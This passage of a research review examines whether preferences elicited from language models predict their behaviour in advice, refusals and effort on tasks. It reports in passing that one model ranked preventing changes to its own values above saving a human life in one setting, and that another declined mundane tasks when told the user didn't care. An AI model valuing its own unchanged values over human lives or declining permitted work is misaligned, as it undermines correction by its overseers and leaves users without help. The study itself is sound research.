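It is less effective at removing ties because a model that picks at random still passes half the time, though one that always names the first country never passes. The researchers call the discarded trials "tied preferences", but some probably contain masked preferences.

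The test also misses one effect of the setting because it counts only consistent answers. According to the trial counts in the appendix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in about 92% of neutral trials but only 72% of Reddit trials, so its choices evidently depended more on order or chance when it was writing for Reddit. The test shows that a setting can change choices based on content, but not how settings affect close pairs.

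### Exchange rates between outcomes

The second experiment in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* repeated the utility elicitation from *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and animals saved. The ranking was broadly similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to its own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog setting and for none in the other three settings.

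Exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's fitted utility to another's, changed more. Across the five settings, the largest ratio for a pair of outcomes was a median of 2.47 times the smallest, ranging from 1.69 times for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That figure compares the two most extreme of five estimates, so random error alone would push it above 1. A typical comparison between two settings gave a factor of 1.55. The ratios are also very sensitive to outcomes with a utility near zero, the value that the researchers assigned to "no change". Suppose a life saved has a utility of 2 in every setting, while $100 has a utility of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in another. The exchange rate falls from 20 to about 7, although the utility of $100 has changed by only 0.2. Near-ties with "no change" may therefore explain many of the largest shifts, which exceeded a factor of 22 for a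 tenth of the pairs. The rate between human lives and $1 million or $100 million should be less sensitive to such small changes, but it still varied by a median factor of 1.89.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or the models adapted their answers to an imagined audience. A person might praise one country in a school essay and another on Reddit without changing her mind. But if a model has no view on which country has cooler people, the word "vlog" could break the tie, much as a sentence about black coffee made models choose "bitter" over "sweet".

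### Choosing a task and carrying it out

Developers can make a choice more realistic by asking the model to act on it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated 3,600 tasks, mostly based on what people ask Claude to do. It showed the model two tasks at a time and asked it to complete whichever it preferred, then ranked the tasks by Elo rating over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament. Swiss tournaments match entrants with similar records, so they produce many close comparisons, but in the system card Anthropic doesn't report separately how the model chose in those cases.

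The model avoided harmful tasks and tended to choose difficult ones. Its ranking was fairly stable when the researchers reworded the question, told it that other agents would do the tasks it didn't choose, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with the original ranking. When they asked which task was most helpful, the correlation was only 0.48, so the model wasn't simply choosing what it judged most useful to people. A commentary on later models, *fable and mythos model welfare*, says that the assessment of Claude Mythos 5 followed similar procedures.

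Eleos AI Research, an outside group, found a weaker connection between stated preferences and choices. In its automated tests of two earlier snapshots of Mythos Preview, the model was consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks, those reports only weakly predicted its choices. It said that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. These results don't show whether the mismatch was concentrated in tasks the model liked about equally.

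Measured preferences may also fail to carry over to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers to elicitation questions and used them to predict the final round of several games, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. Predictions and outcomes differed most consistently in how much money the model itself earned. For the partner's earnings and the environment, the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

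### Donation advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' rankings predict their behaviour in separate conversations. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients. In another conversation, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery named two of the recipients and asked which one to donate to.

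Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but their advice closely matched the rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

But the two questions were very similar. The preference question asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", which is also a sensible basis for advice about donations. A model that associates certain organisations with doing good would answer both questions the same way, whether or not it has a preference about who gets the money. The result shows that the association affects the advice users get, which matters in itself, but it is weaker evidence that the association is a preference.

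The models' preference rankings had almost no correlation with alphabetical order (0.06 to 0.09), so the models weren't choosing alphabetically. Other habits could still have influenced the answers to both questions. The researchers asked about each pair five times, three times in one order and twice in the other, so a model that always named the first entity would favour the one listed first more often by 3–2. If both questions used the same order three times, that habit would make the two rankings agree slightly more.

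High correlations, like low cycle rates, say little about close pairs. If a model sorted the 72 entities into four tiers of 18 and picked at random within each tier, two of its rankings would have an average correlation of

$$1 - \frac{18^2 - 1}{72^2 - 1} \approx 0.94$$

although 24% of all pairs are exact ties. The lowest correlation in the donation test was no higher than that.

Refusals are more persuasive evidence, because the user didn't ask for them. Slama and colleagues repeated the donation question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But one learned association could explain both results. If training taught the models to be wary of controversial organisations, they would rank those organisations lower and be more reluctant to recommend them.

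The refusal data also hint that one model, called Model A, may hesitate over close choices. In the researchers' regression, models refused more than expected when both entities ranked low, but the term that captures this effect also raises predicted refusals when both rank high. For Model A, the fitted equation predicts slightly more attempts needed to get an answer when both entities are well liked than when one is well liked and the other disliked. However, the equation explains only 5% of the variation in Model A's refusals, and for the other four models it predicts the fewest attempts when both entities are well liked. Adding a term for the distance between the two entities would test the idea directly.

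### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

If a model values an outcome, it might do better work to bring that outcome about. Slama and colleagues tested this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user promised to donate a prize to an entity if the model answered correctly. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they ranked highly, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. The differences were under one percentage point. For the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%.

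On longer tasks that involved web searches, programming or computer security, the researchers compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite and found no significant effects. These tests would probably have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. On the security tasks, each model made 400 attempts per group. Even if the attempts were independent, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points for a model that succeeded half the time, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

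Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more sensitive test of effort. They used forced choices, presented in both orders, to rank outcomes for each of seven models. The outcomes covered political policies and saving the lives of people of different religions, people from different countries and animals of different species. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

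For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes, and they could declare a tie. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt with the same judges. These are the shares of untied comparisons that the first-named version won:

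| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Told to make a maximum effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Told "you are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The models wrote better when told to try harder and worse when success would fund something harmful, but how highly they had ranked an outcome made no reliable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the high-ranked outcome. This count is limited evidence, because each combination had only about 138 untied comparisons and needed a win rate of roughly 63% to reach significance. The overall interval is better evidence, and it makes an average win rate much above 54% unlikely.

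Larger incentives didn't clearly raise the win rate either. The slope of the win rate against the gap in utility between the two outcomes was 0.0040, with a 95% interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. When Zhou and Ackerman compared outcomes of increasing utility with a prompt that offered nothing, the slope was 0.0047 (−0.0060 to 0.0154). A regression that adjusted for model, task and type of outcome gave a slope of 0.007 per unit of utility (−0.018 to 0.032). A modest effect remains possible, because at the top of that interval the win rate would rise by about 12 percentage points from the smallest gap in the data to the largest.

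The tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps did favour the high-ranked outcome, by 57.3% to 42.7%. In an online summary, the researchers attribute this to comparisons involving political policies, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked rather than better for those they liked. If so, low-ranked outcomes did sometimes affect behaviour, but perhaps only when they resembled the harmful requests that models are trained to resist.

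### Could the writing test have missed a real preference?

Readers of that summary objected that the models might already have been writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman had checked for this by comparing texts written for high-ranked outcomes with texts written under the ordinary prompt, which didn't tell the models to try harder. The texts for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time (45.7% to 51.4%). The models had room to improve, because telling them to try harder had easily produced better texts than the same ordinary prompt.

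However, telling a model to make a maximum effort is an instruction, and training rewards models for following instructions. The instruction also made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, with more rare words, and the judges tended to favour both changes. The comparison shows that the judges could detect a response to an instruction, but not that a preference for an outcome would change a model's writing in the same way.

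Another objection was that a model could tell the scenario was fake, since few sponsors would save 1,000 people from a terminal illness because an essay won a competition. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes changed the writing under the same conditions, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first reply isn't decisive, because training against harmful requests could affect a model's writing whether or not it believes the offer. The second is more relevant, although models don't always write down what influences them.

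Even a model that believed the offer might have no reason to work harder. A translator who loves pandas may translate no better for a panda charity, because she does careful work for every client. Training a model to be helpful could have a similar effect by rewarding good work whatever the user plans to do with the result. Slama and colleagues also suggest that this training may suppress the effects of preferences, and one reader suggested testing models before they receive it.

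Eleos tried to get around this problem by reducing the pressure to help. Mythos Preview had said it wrote "corporate positivity-speak" only reluctantly. The model wrote it without protest when instructed, but declined many such tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It didn't do the same with other mundane tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't identify desires that motivate models, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their results support the first claim for the kind of incentives they tested. The donation study limits the second, because a model that ranks some groups below others could give advice that reflects that ranking without working harder for the groups it ranks highly.

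### Nobody has tested the near-ties

None of these studies tests separately whether a slight lean in a forced choice carries over to behaviour. The writing experiment avoided near-ties by taking outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each ranking. Even these strong preferences had no reliable effect on the writing, so finding no effect for a close pair wouldn't show that the pair was tied.

Advice is a more promising place to look, because it does track the rankings. A researcher could select pairs with similar scores and ask whether the model recommends the option it slightly favoured in the forced choice. Comparing single answers would be very inefficient. If a model favours X 60% of the time in both questions, two independent answers agree with probability

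$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

This is only 2 percentage points above chance, and detecting it would take about 4,900 comparisons. With access to logits, the researcher could instead measure $d$, the lean with position bias removed, for both the preference question and the donation question, and check whether the two values agree across many close pairs. The values should agree if the leans come from the content of the options, but not if they come from a letter or a position. A shared association could also make them agree, so refusals or the choice of which task to carry out would be a better second measure than another question about which option does more good.
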